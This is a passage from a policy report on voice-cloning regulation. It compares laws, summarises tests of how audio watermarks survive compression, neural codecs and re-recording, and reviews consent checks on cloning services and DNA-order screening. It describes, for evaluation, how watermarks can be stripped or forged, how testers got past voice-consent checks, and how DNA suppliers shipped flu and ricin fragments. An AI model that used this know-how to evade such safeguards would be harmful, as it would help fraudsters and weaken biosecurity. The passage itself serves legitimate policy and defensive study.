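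Courts have meanwhile applied older laws to cloned voices. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *목소리에도 주인이 있다* ("Voices have owners too"), describes several recent cases, beginning with the first Japanese ruling on rights in a voice, issued by the Tokyo District Court on 30 September 2026. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued TikTok's operator to make it remove videos that imitated his voice with AI. The court dismissed the claim because the videos were already gone, but it found that a voice, like a face, symbolises a person, and that using a popular voice to sell goods could violate that person's rights.

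The Tokyo reasoning protects people whose voices have commercial value. It offers little protection to an ordinary person whose voice a fraudster uses to deceive her parents, because the fraudster exploits their trust in her rather than her fame.

A Seoul court examined more closely what consent covers. A singer known for cartoon and advertising theme songs had supplied a company with recordings to train an AI system, and the company then sold a voice-synthesis product based on them. The contract mentioned training data, but not that the result might sound almost exactly like her or that the company might sell it. On 21 July 2025 the court decided that she had not agreed to the sale and ordered the company to stop. The order became final.

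정 concludes that a contract should specify what the company will make, how closely it may resemble the original, and where the company will use it. A consent check that only matches two voices cannot meet this standard. It shows that the right person spoke the words, but she may have agreed to an audiobook and later hear herself in an advertisement. The Korean law behind the order protects only widely known people, and only against business use that violates fair commercial practice, although 정 adds that ordinary Koreans can claim damages when someone misuses their name or face.

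On 8 October 2026, Denmark's government sent parliament a change to copyright law that would forbid people to publish realistic AI imitations of anyone's face or voice without that person's consent. The government hopes the law will take effect in January 2027. Whoever publishes an imitation would have to prove that the person imitated agreed to it. Without that rule, the person imitated would have to prove that she never gave permission, which is hard. The usual remedies in copyright law are removal and compensation, so victims would often have to start the case themselves.

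The Danish proposal applies to publication, whether the publisher used a hosted service, a foreign service or downloaded weights. It would not obviously cover a cloned voice in a private telephone call, because the caller publishes nothing. Many voice frauds work this way, though fraud is already a crime.

A British campaign, Save Our Voices Now, wants the AI developer to prove consent instead, and British courts to enforce this against any platform with users in the country. A hosted service could comply by keeping a consent recording for every voice. A developer of open weights doesn't know who uses them, so it could not prove consent for the clips they make. The proposal might stop companies with assets in Britain from releasing open weights, while anonymous and foreign developers continued to do so.

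### Rules on telephone calls and elections

Since 1991, American law has restricted telephone calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices, including clones of real people, count as artificial. A caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's consent in advance, except in an emergency. People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

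The ruling requires consent from the person who answers the telephone. Even a politician who lends his own voice to an automated campaign needs permission from the voters he calls. The ruling imposes no duty on the company that made the clone, and it applies whether the audio came from a hosted service or a private computer. The law also covers callers abroad who ring American numbers, although the FCC may be unable to collect fines from them. It is less certain that the ruling covers a fraudster who speaks live through voice-changing software, since a person is then doing the talking.

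It has also carried less legal weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could now disagree that a cloned voice is "artificial", though that seems unlikely for a recorded message, which the law also covers as prerecorded.

*Is This Real?* lists state laws in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey on impersonating candidates and on synthetic media in political messages. Like the FCC's ruling, these laws target how people use a fake, not how they make it.

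### Duties on tools compared with duties on uses

| Rule | Someone who only publishes weights | Hosted service | Person who uses the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | No duty | Must mark audio | Must disclose deepfakes, except in personal use |
| California | Download sites must refuse unmarked systems from 2027 | Must mark audio if it has over a million monthly users | No duty |
| China | No direct duty | Must label audio | Must declare AI content when posting it |
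| Tennessee | Liable if the tool mainly makes unauthorised copies | Liable on the same condition | Liable for knowingly publishing without permission |
| Denmark (bill) | No new duty | No new duty | Must prove consent when publishing |
| FCC ruling | No duty | No duty | Needs consent from the person called |

The case for placing legal duties on the suppliers of voice-cloning tools is that there are far fewer suppliers than users. If a service with a million customers adds a watermark, it marks the audio they all produce, even if they have never heard of the law. The mark is in place before any harm occurs, and a bank or newspaper can check a clip without knowing who made it.

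But a tool duty reaches only suppliers that a regulator can find and punish, and the table shows that few of these rules apply to published weights. The duty also burdens every user, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, makes this complaint about text watermarks. A mark reveals only that someone used AI, and he expects hostile readers to treat that as proof of cheating. The same could happen with speech. A patient who speaks through a clone of her own voice would produce marked audio, and a bank that automatically rejected such audio would lock her out along with the impostors.

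Use duties avoid this problem because they depend on what a person does with the clone. They also give no advantage to someone who switches tools, since an unauthorised advertisement is just as illegal with audio from a downloaded model. In principle, this makes them the better protection against displacement, but enforcing them requires identifying the offender, usually after the damage is done. A victim can trace a dubbing company through its address or bank account, but may have no such way to trace a fraudster using a prepaid telephone in another country.

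Watermark rules can make consent rules easier to enforce. If a watermark identifies the service that generated a recording, and the service's records identify the account that made it, a victim could more easily enforce her rights against someone who is otherwise anonymous. California's unique identifier and China's content number are therefore more useful to victims than a mark showing only that the audio is synthetic.

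### Do marking rules bind only those who already comply?

Nemecek and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company announces a watermark and takes credit for it but keeps the details secret. No law yet specifies how much damage a watermark must survive. California requires a disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only as far as is technically feasible. A company that uses a strong watermark can also lose customers to competitors that sell unmarked audio. Nemecek and colleagues want shared tests, independent auditors and penalties tied to the results, much as accredited laboratories already test encryption products for the American government.

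Critics can also argue that the law changes very little if careful companies would have added marks anyway and careless ones publish weights that Article 50 does not cover. OpenAI, for example, watermarked the audio from Voice Engine in 2024, before any of these marking rules applied to it. Masnick adds that deepfakes have done much less harm than people feared, so honest users bear the burden of solving a minor problem. This argument is weaker for voice than for text or video, because criminals have already used fake voices to steal money.

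Most people, including many who mean harm, use whatever is easiest. Good open models were already free to download in January 2024, yet the man who made the fake Biden call used a paid hosted service. A law that requires large services to mark synthetic speech by default would therefore catch some misuse, even though anyone could avoid the marking.

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful clips a month, 700 of them with large services. If all of those services add marks and the makers of 30% of those clips switch to unmarked tools, 490 clips still carry a mark. This would help investigators considerably but listeners much less, because the other 510 clips would have no mark, and the absence of one would be poor evidence that a voice was real. Nobody has measured how many people would switch.

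A legal default can also spread beyond the jurisdiction that sets it. Masnick reports that Anthropic applied its text watermark worldwide because it saw no durable way to limit the mark to the EU. He doubts that explanation, since websites often treat countries differently. Nemecek and colleagues give a counterexample. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a text watermark only for the EU and for users elsewhere who opt in. Speech companies could take either approach. OpenAI began watermarking GPT-Live audio on 31 July 2026, two days before Article 50 took effect, which suggests that the law at least influenced the timing.

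### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to enforce the European marking duty, which reached older systems only on 2 December 2026. National authorities will handle most of the enforcement. According to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), Poland was the first EU country to finish setting up such an authority, which opened on 28 October and can inspect companies, order changes and impose fines. Common technical standards for the marks were still unfinished in December, and until they exist, a company accused of using a weak watermark can argue that there is no agreed standard to judge it by.

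Most of the known results come from private lawsuits and older laws. The Seoul order stopped a product from being sold. In July 2025 a federal court in New York rejected most of the voice actors' copyright claims against an AI company for cloning and selling their voices, but allowed their claims over the commercial use of their identities to continue. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the fake Biden call $6 million under a law against disguising the caller's number. He had made the call before the FCC issued its ruling on AI voices.

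In each of these cases, the victims or the authorities could name the defendant. Someone who clones a voice on their own computer and calls from abroad breaks several of the same laws, but a court can't act against them until an investigator identifies them.

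## Tests of audio watermarks

Laws that require companies to mark synthetic speech will work only if a detector can still find the mark after people compress, share and replay the recording. Tests since 2024 show that many marks survive common formats such as MP3, but often disappear when a recording passes through a newer AI-based codec or when someone plays it aloud and records it again.

### How a trained watermark works

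*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, which later researchers often use as a benchmark. It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector. After a speech service produces a recording, which contains 16,000 numbers for each second of sound, the generator uses it to produce a much fainter signal of the same length. The service adds this signal to the recording and gives the result to the user.

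The two networks are trained together to keep the mark detectable but inaudible. People struggle to hear a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range, so the generator learns to hide the mark under the speech. The training software also adds noise and echo, filters the sound and changes its speed, so the generator learns to make marks that are more likely to survive such edits.

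The detector scores each of the 16,000 points in a second of audio between 0 and 1. It reports a mark if the average score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. If someone replaces four seconds of a ten-second recording with marked synthetic speech, and that part is scored at 1 and the rest at 0, the average is 0.4 and the detector reports no mark. The individual scores would still show which four seconds were synthetic.

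AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels. A company could use them to identify versions of its model or individual customers. To read a label, the software compares the recovered bits with every label the company has issued and picks the closest. When San Roman and colleagues tried this with 10,000 possible labels on edited recordings, they identified the right one for 56% of all clips. Of the clips in which they detected a mark, they gave 12% the wrong label. A company that used such labels to suspend customers would therefore need additional evidence.

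Researchers judge a detector by its detection rate, the share of marked recordings it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of unmarked recordings it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both, so a high detection rate means little without the false positive rate. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) gives an extreme example. After recordings had passed through one AI codec eight times, AudioSeal's detector still flagged 82% of the marked ones but also flagged 75% of the unmarked ones.

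Software can also look for signs of synthesis in recordings that nobody has marked. San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a classifier trained to recognise speech from Meta's Voicebox. Both perfectly separated Voicebox's output from original recordings. But when the genuine recordings had gone through software that rebuilds a waveform, the classifier wrongly flagged 11% to 19% of them, while AudioSeal flagged none. Watermarks therefore have an advantage over classifiers, but only when somebody has added one to the recording.

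### What the error rates mean for a million clips

Suppose a platform receives a million clips, 1% of them synthetic, and 60% of the synthetic clips carry a watermark. The platform's detector finds 95% of watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine clips.

| Type of clip | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, marked | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 |
| Synthetic, unmarked | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
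| Genuine | 990,000 | 990 | 989,010 |

The detector catches 5,700 synthetic clips, misses 4,300 and wrongly flags 990 genuine ones. About 85% of its flags are correct.

Most of the missed clips never had a watermark. A perfect detector would catch only 300 more clips, while raising the watermarked share from 60% to 90% would let the current detector catch 2,850 more. To help platforms recognise more synthetic speech, a regulator would gain more from getting additional suppliers to watermark their output than from demanding a better detector.

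The false positive rate matters just as much, because genuine clips are common. Many researchers report results at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the platform would wrongly flag 9,900 genuine clips, more than the 5,700 synthetic ones it caught. Nemecek and colleagues propose a scorecard that gives its top score to a detector that finds at least 90% of watermarks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for the largest platforms. San Roman and colleagues calculate that a platform with a billion clips a day would have to check a million by hand at that rate.

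### Compression, telephone lines and re-recording

*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether audio watermarks survive editing. It used 20,000 clips in 25 languages, balanced by sex and age, and another 20,000 from English audiobooks. The researchers marked the clips with AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark, and set each detector's threshold so that false positives and false negatives both stayed below 1% on unedited clips. The marks generally survived filtering, echo and moderate changes of speed. But some forms of compression removed the marks while keeping the speech quality good, particularly forms that were not used in training the systems. Under some edits, AudioSeal also missed marks at different rates for men and women.

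Newer codecs have made this weakness worse. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) tested AudioSeal, WavMark and a new watermark on 1,000 clips, allowing 1% false positives. The new watermark was trained with two of the newer neural codecs, which rebuild speech from tokens.

| Handling | AudioSeal | WavMark | New mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| MP3 at 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 87% |
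| Opus, common in internet calls, at the same rate | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98% | 89% |
| Echo of a real room | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| Four newer neural codecs | 1–2% | 0–2% | 63–84% |

With 1% false positives, a detection rate of 1% is no better than flagging clips at random, so the newer codecs had in effect erased the AudioSeal and WavMark marks. This is probably because these codecs keep only the information needed to rebuild convincing speech and discard the faint watermark signal. If telephone or messaging services adopt them, an ordinary call could remove a mark by accident.

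The new mark did much better on the newer codecs, including two that were not used in its training, but worse on almost everything else. Training against one codec also gives little protection against others. A version trained on a single older codec was detected 99.7% of the time after that codec, but at most 7% of the time after each of five others. Developers can prepare a mark for the processing they know about, but recordings may circulate for years and pass through formats that do not exist yet.

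Opus compression removed many marks in AudioMarkBench, but in Juvela's test AudioSeal's detector still found every mark after Opus compression. AudioMarkBench applied each type of edit at several strengths, which may explain the difference. A claim that a mark "survives compression" should therefore specify the format and the compression strength.

**Telephone lines.** Traditional telephone lines carry little sound above about 3.4 kilohertz. When Juvela removed everything above 4 kilohertz, AudioSeal's detection rate stayed at 100%, while the new mark's fell to 69%. *StreamMark* (2026) reports over 99.89% accuracy in recovering a hidden message after Opus compression, and 87% after MP3 compression at a very low 8 kilobits per second. These results are encouraging for calls that use existing formats, but the tests used software that imitates only one part of a call at a time.

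*CallShield* (2026) describes a system that authenticates a caller by spreading a 16-bit message over 0.64 seconds of the call. The tests applied simulated distortions to between 20% and 80% of the signal, where 20% represented typical telephone conditions. The message survived a wide range of distortions, but the paper concludes that a watermark alone is not enough for secure communication.

**Re-recording** does more damage. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, played marked recordings through a loudspeaker and captured them with a microphone. With the two half a metre apart, most of the nine marking systems returned almost random messages. At five metres, none passed. The exact figures are unreliable because each system was tested on only five clips, but such a small sample can't explain a fall from nearly perfect to guesswork. Under the EU's code of practice, marks should survive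 re-recording, and none of these nine would reliably do so across a room.

Small changes in testing can also make the same system look much better or worse. Nemecek and colleagues applied AudioSeal to five clips from AudioGen, a generator of sound effects, and detected all five watermarks. After making two routine edits to each clip, they detected the mark in only one of the ten edited versions. In similar tests of image and video watermarks, 19 of the 20 edited samples remained detectable. San Roman and colleagues had reported almost perfect results for AudioSeal after similar edits. However, they chose the best detection threshold separately for each edit, which a bank could not do because it would not know how a recording had been edited. The two studies' edits also differed in strength, and watermarks may survive editing less well in sound effects than in speech.

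### Deliberate removal and forgery

Compressing a file is only one way to try to remove a watermark. Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking systems against 109 versions of 22 removal methods, using more than 200,000 marked recordings of speech and music. None of the systems withstood every version, and some of the successful attempts left the sound in good quality.

An attack's success depends partly on what the attacker knows. San Roman and colleagues found that attackers with a copy of AudioSeal's detector could increase its errors by around 80% without much loss of sound quality. Attackers without a copy had to degrade the sound noticeably to get a smaller effect. The researchers therefore advise companies to keep their detectors' weights private. AudioSeal models are publicly available, and outside researchers have tested them, so a company that follows this advice would have to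 train its own version.

An attacker might instead add a false mark to a genuine recording, for example to make a politician's real words look synthetic. In AudioMarkBench, such forgery worked only with full access to the marking system. This result is more encouraging than those on removal, but the possibility of forgery is another reason not to treat a mark as proof.

Wen and colleagues also point out that nobody can repair a mark in a recording already in circulation. A speech service cannot recall every copy to replace a weak mark.

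### Marks inside the model

AudioSeal adds its mark after the model generates the audio. This works for a hosted service, because the customer receives only the marked recording. *P2Mark* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach fails with open weights, because users can disable a separate marking step by changing a few lines of code.

Records kept by the developer cannot fill this gap either. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that storing everything a model generates and checking suspicious clips against the archive requires a lot of storage, threatens users' privacy, and does not work for open models.

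Ren and colleagues instead put the mark into the weights that turn the model's internal description of speech into sound. They replace the original weights *W*₀ with

*W* = *W*₀ + *BSA*.

The developer trains two small tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, once. A third table, *S*, depends on the chosen message, so the developer can change the message without retraining. The developer publishes only the combined weights, *W*. The user has no separate marking step to delete, because the same weights produce both the speech and the mark. In tests on two speech generators, the researchers recovered every bit of 16-bit and 32-bit messages from unedited output. The mark slightly reduced sound quality, and longer messages reduced it more.

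Built-in marks can also last longer than added ones. The mark in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* influences which speech tokens the model chooses. After eight passes through the codec of Moshi, a conversational speech model, the detector found 81% of these marks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of unmarked speech. AudioSeal's detection rate fell to 0.2% after a single pass. In *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a mark that can identify the customer who requested a recording. They recovered an average of 87.6% of its bits after other AI models had rebuilt the speech.

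Guessing would recover 50% of the bits, so 87.6% is less impressive than it looks. If each bit of a 16-bit message independently had an 87.6% chance of being right, the whole message would be right only 12% of the time (0.876^16). A company can still choose the closest label on its list, and the researchers tested this with up to 10,000 users. But the more customers a company has, the more likely damaged bits are to match the wrong customer.

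Building in a watermark can make the speech sound worse. *VocBulwark* (Liu, Li and Yin, 2026) added a 100-bit watermark to several programs that generate waveforms. On a standard quality measure (maximum about 4.5), one program's score fell from 3.66 to 2.88, while another's rose from 3.34 to 3.49. A developer might therefore have to choose between a strong watermark and the best sound.

A built-in mark is not permanent either. Ren and colleagues say users cannot delete theirs, but people who have a model's weights can train them further, and volunteers have made this possible for VibeVoice. Evidence from text models suggests that further training weakens a mark. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a mark trained into a language model's weights. Its detection rate was 70% after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500, with 5% false positives. The best competing methods did worse. Speech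 models may behave differently, but a regulator should not assume that their marks would survive further training.

Another method is to watermark a model's training recordings so that the model reproduces the watermark in the speech it generates. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes this as less practical and less robust than adding a watermark after generation.

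Even a perfect built-in watermark would reveal less about the users of an open model than about the users of a hosted service. Everyone who downloads the same file gets the same mark, so an investigator could identify the model but not the person. The mark would still help platforms label audio from people who never tried to remove it, but not audio from the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

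### Detectors that read only one company's mark

Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxWatermark*, tested whether one detector could recognise many kinds of watermark. They applied ten marking methods to speech in 25 languages, trained a detector on six of them, and tested it on three methods it had not encountered, with unfamiliar languages or accents. Its score fell from 88 on familiar material to about 63, on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of marked from unmarked clips. The score fell to about 54 when the clips had undergone ordinary handling. In one of the two test sets, the detector found only 9% of the marked clips.

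Running a separate detector for each company's mark would multiply the false alarms. Suppose that a platform runs a million clips through 30 detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of genuine clips. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a genuine clip is

1 − 0.999^30,

or about 3%. The platform would wrongly flag about 29,000 of its 990,000 genuine clips instead of 990. A law that requires every company to mark its output, but lets each use a different method, could make a verdict less reliable as more companies comply.

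The public signal suggested in the EU's code would reduce this problem if it is as durable as the marks themselves. Companies could also share a single mark, but then one leaked detector would help people remove that mark from all the companies' recordings. Nemecek and colleagues note that a public detector lets anyone check a clip but also lets an attacker test whether an attempt to remove the mark worked. They suggest limiting how often the public can query a detector while giving accredited auditors more access.

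### Signatures in genomes and attribution of engineered DNA

None of the main controls on dual-use biology marks the finished product, but biologists have shown that such marking is possible. *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome* (Gibson et al., 2010) describes how researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute wrote four signatures into a bacterium's DNA. The signatures spelled out contributors' names, quotations and an email address in a code that translates DNA into letters. They allowed the researchers to distinguish their synthetic genome from the natural one it copied.

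A genome signature has much the same weakness as a watermark added by separate code. The laboratory chooses to include it, and someone who remakes the DNA can leave it out. The cell does not need the signature, so mutations can gradually damage it. A signature could help an honest laboratory recognise its own organism after an accident, but its absence is almost no evidence of where an organism came from, because natural genomes and most engineered ones lack one.

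Software can attribute engineered DNA to a laboratory without the designer's cooperation by learning to recognise the laboratory's habits, such as reusing certain pieces of DNA. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep Learning to Predict the Lab-of-Origin of Engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on about 42,000 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. Its top prediction was correct 48% of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its top ten predictions 70% of the time. Alley and colleagues (2020), in *A Machine Learning Toolkit for Genetic Engineering Attribution to Facilitate Biosecurity*, reached 70% accuracy with a single prediction among more than 1,300 laboratories.

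This software is more like the classifier for Voicebox than like AudioSeal. It can work on a design whose maker wanted to stay anonymous, so moving a project to a less careful laboratory does not automatically defeat it. But it can only name laboratories whose earlier work it was trained on, and its first guess is wrong in three cases out of ten, which is far too often to support an accusation. Investigators could use it to decide where to look first.

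### What a mark can establish

A watermark is most useful when someone makes a recording with an honest service and does not try to hide that. A platform can then label the recording automatically, and investigators can trace it through the service's records. Even then, *Watermarking across Modalities* recommends treating AudioSeal as a filter for suspicious recordings, not as definitive proof.

The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence. Suppose a bank has 1,000 suspicious recordings, half of them synthetic, and uses the detector from the earlier example. If 60% of the synthetic recordings carry marks, about 30% of the recordings in which the detector finds no mark are still synthetic. But fraudsters have a reason to prefer tools that don't add marks. If only 10% of the synthetic recordings carry them, that share rises to about 48%, barely below the 50% the bank started with.

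Marking genuine speech could address this more directly. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a smartphone system that emits sound too high to hear and measures how it reflects from the caller's moving face. The phone encodes these movements as a mark in the outgoing speech, and the recipient's phone checks that the speech and the movements match. In tests with 22 speakers on eight smartphones, the system delayed the call by less than a fifth of a second. A missing mark would be a reason for caution, but both people need the app, so a call from a relative who had not installed it would also fail the check.

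## Tests of consent checks for voices and screening of DNA orders

A consent check takes place when a customer asks a service to copy a voice, before there is a recording to watermark. The service has to decide whether the speaker agreed. Companies that make DNA to order face a similar decision, because a few of the sequences customers request could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. Both kinds of supplier have to judge strangers on limited information, and both lose business if they delay or turn away honest customers. Researchers have tested both by placing requests that a careful supplier should question.

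### Consumer Reports' test of six cloning services

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* in March 2025. It chose six companies that offered free or cheap voice cloning and had different safeguards. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each company's product, using publicly available audio. Brookman (2025) described the results to a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

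| Service | What it required before cloning | Account needed only a name or email address |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | The user's own assurance | No |
| Speechify | The user's own assurance | Yes |
| PlayHT | The user's own assurance | Yes |
| Lovo | The user's own assurance | Yes |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | No |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Yes |

The researchers easily cloned the voice with the four services that relied on the user's assurance, usually a ticked box. Resemble AI's check was not much harder to pass. NBC Miami reports that the researchers got around it by playing a recording from a computer. Descript did best, because its users had to record a specific statement that no existing clip of the speaker was likely to contain. Someone could still fake that statement with another cloning service, and easily with any of the four that required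 only the user's assurance.

Descript had the strictest consent check but collected very little information about its customers. ElevenLabs had a weaker check but collected more information, so a fake made there might have been easier to trace. Brookman recommends requiring both a unique script for the speaker to read and a credit card that links the audio to a customer. He also wants companies to block phrases common in scams, which would help even when the speaker has agreed to the clone.

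The researchers chose the six services for their differences, so the sample is not representative, and the result does not mean that two thirds of all services rely on a ticked box. They tried to copy an ordinary employee's voice, and a service might have treated a famous voice differently. They also did not test open models, which have no supplier to ask for consent. But even one success would show that a stranger could pass a service's check, and the researchers succeeded easily with four of the six.

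In an earlier test in May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American campaign group, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools. It concluded that such tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

### Changes since the test

Speechify later asked users to read a script aloud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that when testers said different words, Speechify accepted the recording. Users could also skip the reading by uploading a file. The only other consent check was a box to tick next to a name field, where users could enter a false name.

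The testers cloned a private person and then President Biden, and had the Biden clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire call. Speechify also accepted text from known scams, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. The testers had a reason to emphasise failures, since the document urges state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to act against the company, and they do not report how many attempts they made. Still, their finding about the script is easy to check. In one respect the script is worse than none, because a customer who sees it may believe that Speechify protects other people's voices.

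In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how they confirm a speaker's consent, how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules, and what share of those users they had caught before the users cloned a voice. ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). The other three did not immediately respond to Axios. Blocking famous voices would not have stopped Consumer Reports from cloning its employee's voice, and most victims of family-emergency scams hear an ordinary person's voice.

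### From a ticked box to a live reading

Consent checks come in roughly three grades.

| Check | What it can establish | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | The user claimed to have permission | A lie |
| Recorded set statement, matched to the voice | A voice like the speaker's said the words | A clone of the speaker saying them |
| Live reading of a fresh sentence, matched to the voice | A voice like the speaker's said new words just now | A clone made quickly with another tool |

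A ticked box has some value because a company can suspend a customer who lied and a court can treat the lie as evidence, but it deters only people who fear being caught.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) presents a design for the strictest grade and includes free code. A language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. In the first, the speaker names the cloning model and consents. The second is about an everyday subject and adds a wider range of sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, because an uploaded file could be an old or edited recording. The cloning model starts only if speech-recognition software confirms that the spoken words match the sentences.

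The model copies the voice from the consent recording itself, so no separate comparison is needed to confirm that the person who consented is the person copied. A service that uses older recordings instead has to confirm that they come from the same speaker. Hugging Face acknowledges that someone could generate the consent sentence with another speech model, and suggests checking where the audio came from as a possible remedy. Anyone who runs the code privately could also delete the consent check.

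Alania-2, the Turkish system from Saygili and colleagues, requires a live reading for its closest clones. It draws each sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. The software must recognise the words and match the voice to the uploaded recordings. The service also refuses to generate any sentence that a speaker is currently being asked to read, so nobody can pass the check with the service's own quick clones.

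In a test with 13 speakers, the voice comparison wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of readings by someone else. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only 84 pairs of recordings. It must be an estimate rather than a count, since one rejection in 84 would be 1.2%. The second figure comes from 2,460 pairs, but those pairs involve the same 13 people.

More importantly, the impostors in this test were other people speaking in their own voices, whereas a fraudster would use a clone. In the same team's measurements, quick clones scored 0.56 to 0.67 for similarity to the real speaker, and the check accepts anything above 0.45. If both figures use the same scale, the check would accept many clones. The service's block on its own tool would not affect clones made elsewhere, so the least careful cloning service would then weaken the checks at all the others.

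A stricter check still slows an attack and forces the attacker to use a second tool, which may be enough to stop a teenager planning a prank. It also gives the service a recording that investigators can examine.

None of these checks establishes what the speaker agreed to, which was the main issue in the Seoul case about a singer's recordings. A right to withdraw consent helps with this problem. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) reports that the video company HeyGen requires verified consent and lets speakers have their voices removed at any time. Removing a voice cannot recall clips that customers have already downloaded.

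### What the checks cost honest users

A live reading takes most people less than a minute. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, the check would reject 50 of every 10,000 honest speakers, and most of them could try again.

The burden is much greater for people who can no longer speak. They have some of the best reasons to clone a voice, and many have old recordings of themselves, but they cannot read a new sentence aloud. A stricter check can therefore harm them more than a weaker one. Someone with a disease that will take her speech could record a set statement while she still can and use it years later, but she could not do this with a sentence that expires in 15 minutes. Hugging Face suggests letting speakers save their consent recording for later use, which would help people who know in advance that they will need it. For the others, a hospital could confirm the patient's identity and wishes,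 as OpenAI's early partners were able to do. Relatives who want to clone the voice of someone who has died face the same obstacle, although it is less clear that a service should remove it for them.

Speech-recognition software may also misunderstand people with unusual speech, including some deaf people, and a trial with 13 speakers gives little idea of how often that would happen. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants helped design speech tools. They wanted services to keep consent checks, and asked for explicit consent and clear information about how a service stores and uses cloned voices. They also worried that a false copy could affect how seriously other people take them.

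Matching a voice also means collecting biometric data. Saygili and colleagues ask for separate permission to do this, never store the numerical voiceprint, and delete the uploaded recordings seven days after training. A service that kept the recordings would have better evidence in a fraud investigation, but a hacker could steal good recordings of thousands of voices.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

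Scientists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this as the step where a digital design becomes a physical substance, and therefore a natural place for a safeguard.

Careful suppliers check both the order and the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. Staff then consider whether the customer is who they claim to be, the institution is real, and the stated purpose makes sense. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, publishes free forms and step-by-step guidance for these decisions, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. It provides one form for every new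 customer and a longer one for orders that raise concern.

Some DNA sequences are dangerous regardless of who orders them, and software can recognise many of these. A voice-cloning service has no equivalent check, because a recording of an ordinary person's voice doesn't show whether she agreed to have it cloned.

DNA screening software works well on clear cases. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous ones and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly.

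Many DNA sequences are hard to classify as benign or dangerous. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) reports that an industry group agreed on whether 76.4% of its test sequences were benign or potentially dangerous. Members disagreed about 5.1%, and scientists knew too little about the rest to classify them. A supplier that questions a doubtful order may lose the customer, while one that ships it may later face a penalty. Beal and Alexanian propose marking these sequences as disputed, so that regulators can enforce the rules on the others without waiting for experts to agree.

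### Orders sent to 38 DNA suppliers

A company may not act on a warning even if its screening software scores well. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested the whole process by ordering pieces of DNA from 38 suppliers. The pieces came from the 1918 influenza virus and, in some orders, from the toxin ricin. The customer was an invented person with no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was an office without a laboratory. Law enforcement knew about the test. An account republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center dates the suppliers' practices to October 2023.

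Thirty-six of the 38 companies shipped the DNA. Only one of those 36 asked for evidence that someone else had authorised the work, and it asked because of the ricin sequence. It shipped the influenza pieces without comment.

Law enforcement contacts then said they would speak to the companies. Several weeks later, Edison and colleagues placed a more obvious order with eight American suppliers outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed to screen orders. All eight shipped without asking for authorisation or verifying the customer's identity.

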